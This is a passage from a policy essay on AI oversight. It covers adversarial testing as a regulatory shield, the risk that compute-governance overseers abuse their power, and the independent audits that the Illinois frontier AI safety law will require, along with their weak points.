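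If computer-checked proofs about programs became easier to produce, they could reduce the work for human reviewers, who would still have to decide whether a proof covered the real system, including its staff and cables. Until there are enough independent checkers, a regulator should treat a review that finds no problems as provisional.

### A passed test as a shield

A regulator could answer critics by pointing to a test in which every attack had failed, much as Swiss Post cited thousands of failed attacks. The regulator should have to publish what testers could access, how long they worked and what the rules excluded. A separate body should announce the results, and opponents should be able to nominate testers. These measures would make exaggerated claims easier to expose but would not prevent them.

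An overseer could also use its access to gain power over the companies or countries it inspects. Baker and colleagues propose limiting checks to the largest computing projects and requiring several parties to approve enforcement through the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that no prototype exists of a system that requires several parties to approve a training run before it starts. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues support faster work on verification but want to avoid a regulator that could concentrate power in a few companies.

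A sound tool can still enforce an unfair rule, so a successful attack on the tool should not be the only way to restrain the overseer. People affected by the rule also need a court or parliament that can change it.

### What Illinois will require

So far, the law has gone further in auditing AI companies than in opening verification tools. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large developers of the most advanced AI. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires them.

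Under the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, the annual audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the company complies with the Act, which requires it to publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of advanced models and must explain each failure to comply.

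The company must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily, whereas an Illinois auditor will have a legal basis for requesting it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must keep the full version for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterward, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

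The weak points resemble those of Swiss certification before 2019. The company hires its own auditor, just as Swiss Post ordered most examinations of its own system. Illinois forbids the company and the auditor to have a financial interest in each other and bars fees that depend on the result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract may still hesitate to criticise a client. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms that stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors, and other ways of paying for audits. Illinois could choose the auditors itself and charge the companies, which would be closer to the Swiss rule that the Confederation orders the examinations.

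The audit also tests compliance, which is narrower than safety, so a company might pass by carefully following a modest safety plan. Outsiders cannot repeat the audit from a redacted report, and the audit requirement gives them no right to test the models. Because the Act bars private lawsuits, someone who found a false statement would have to persuade the authorities to take action. Employees have better protection. They can report anonymously inside the company or use a hotline run by the state's attorney general.

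The audit does not cover how state officials respond to the reports they receive. Illinois could publish its response to each failure an auditor finds, and let auditors state publicly when they think a redaction is unjustified. METR already has that right under its agreement with Anthropic.
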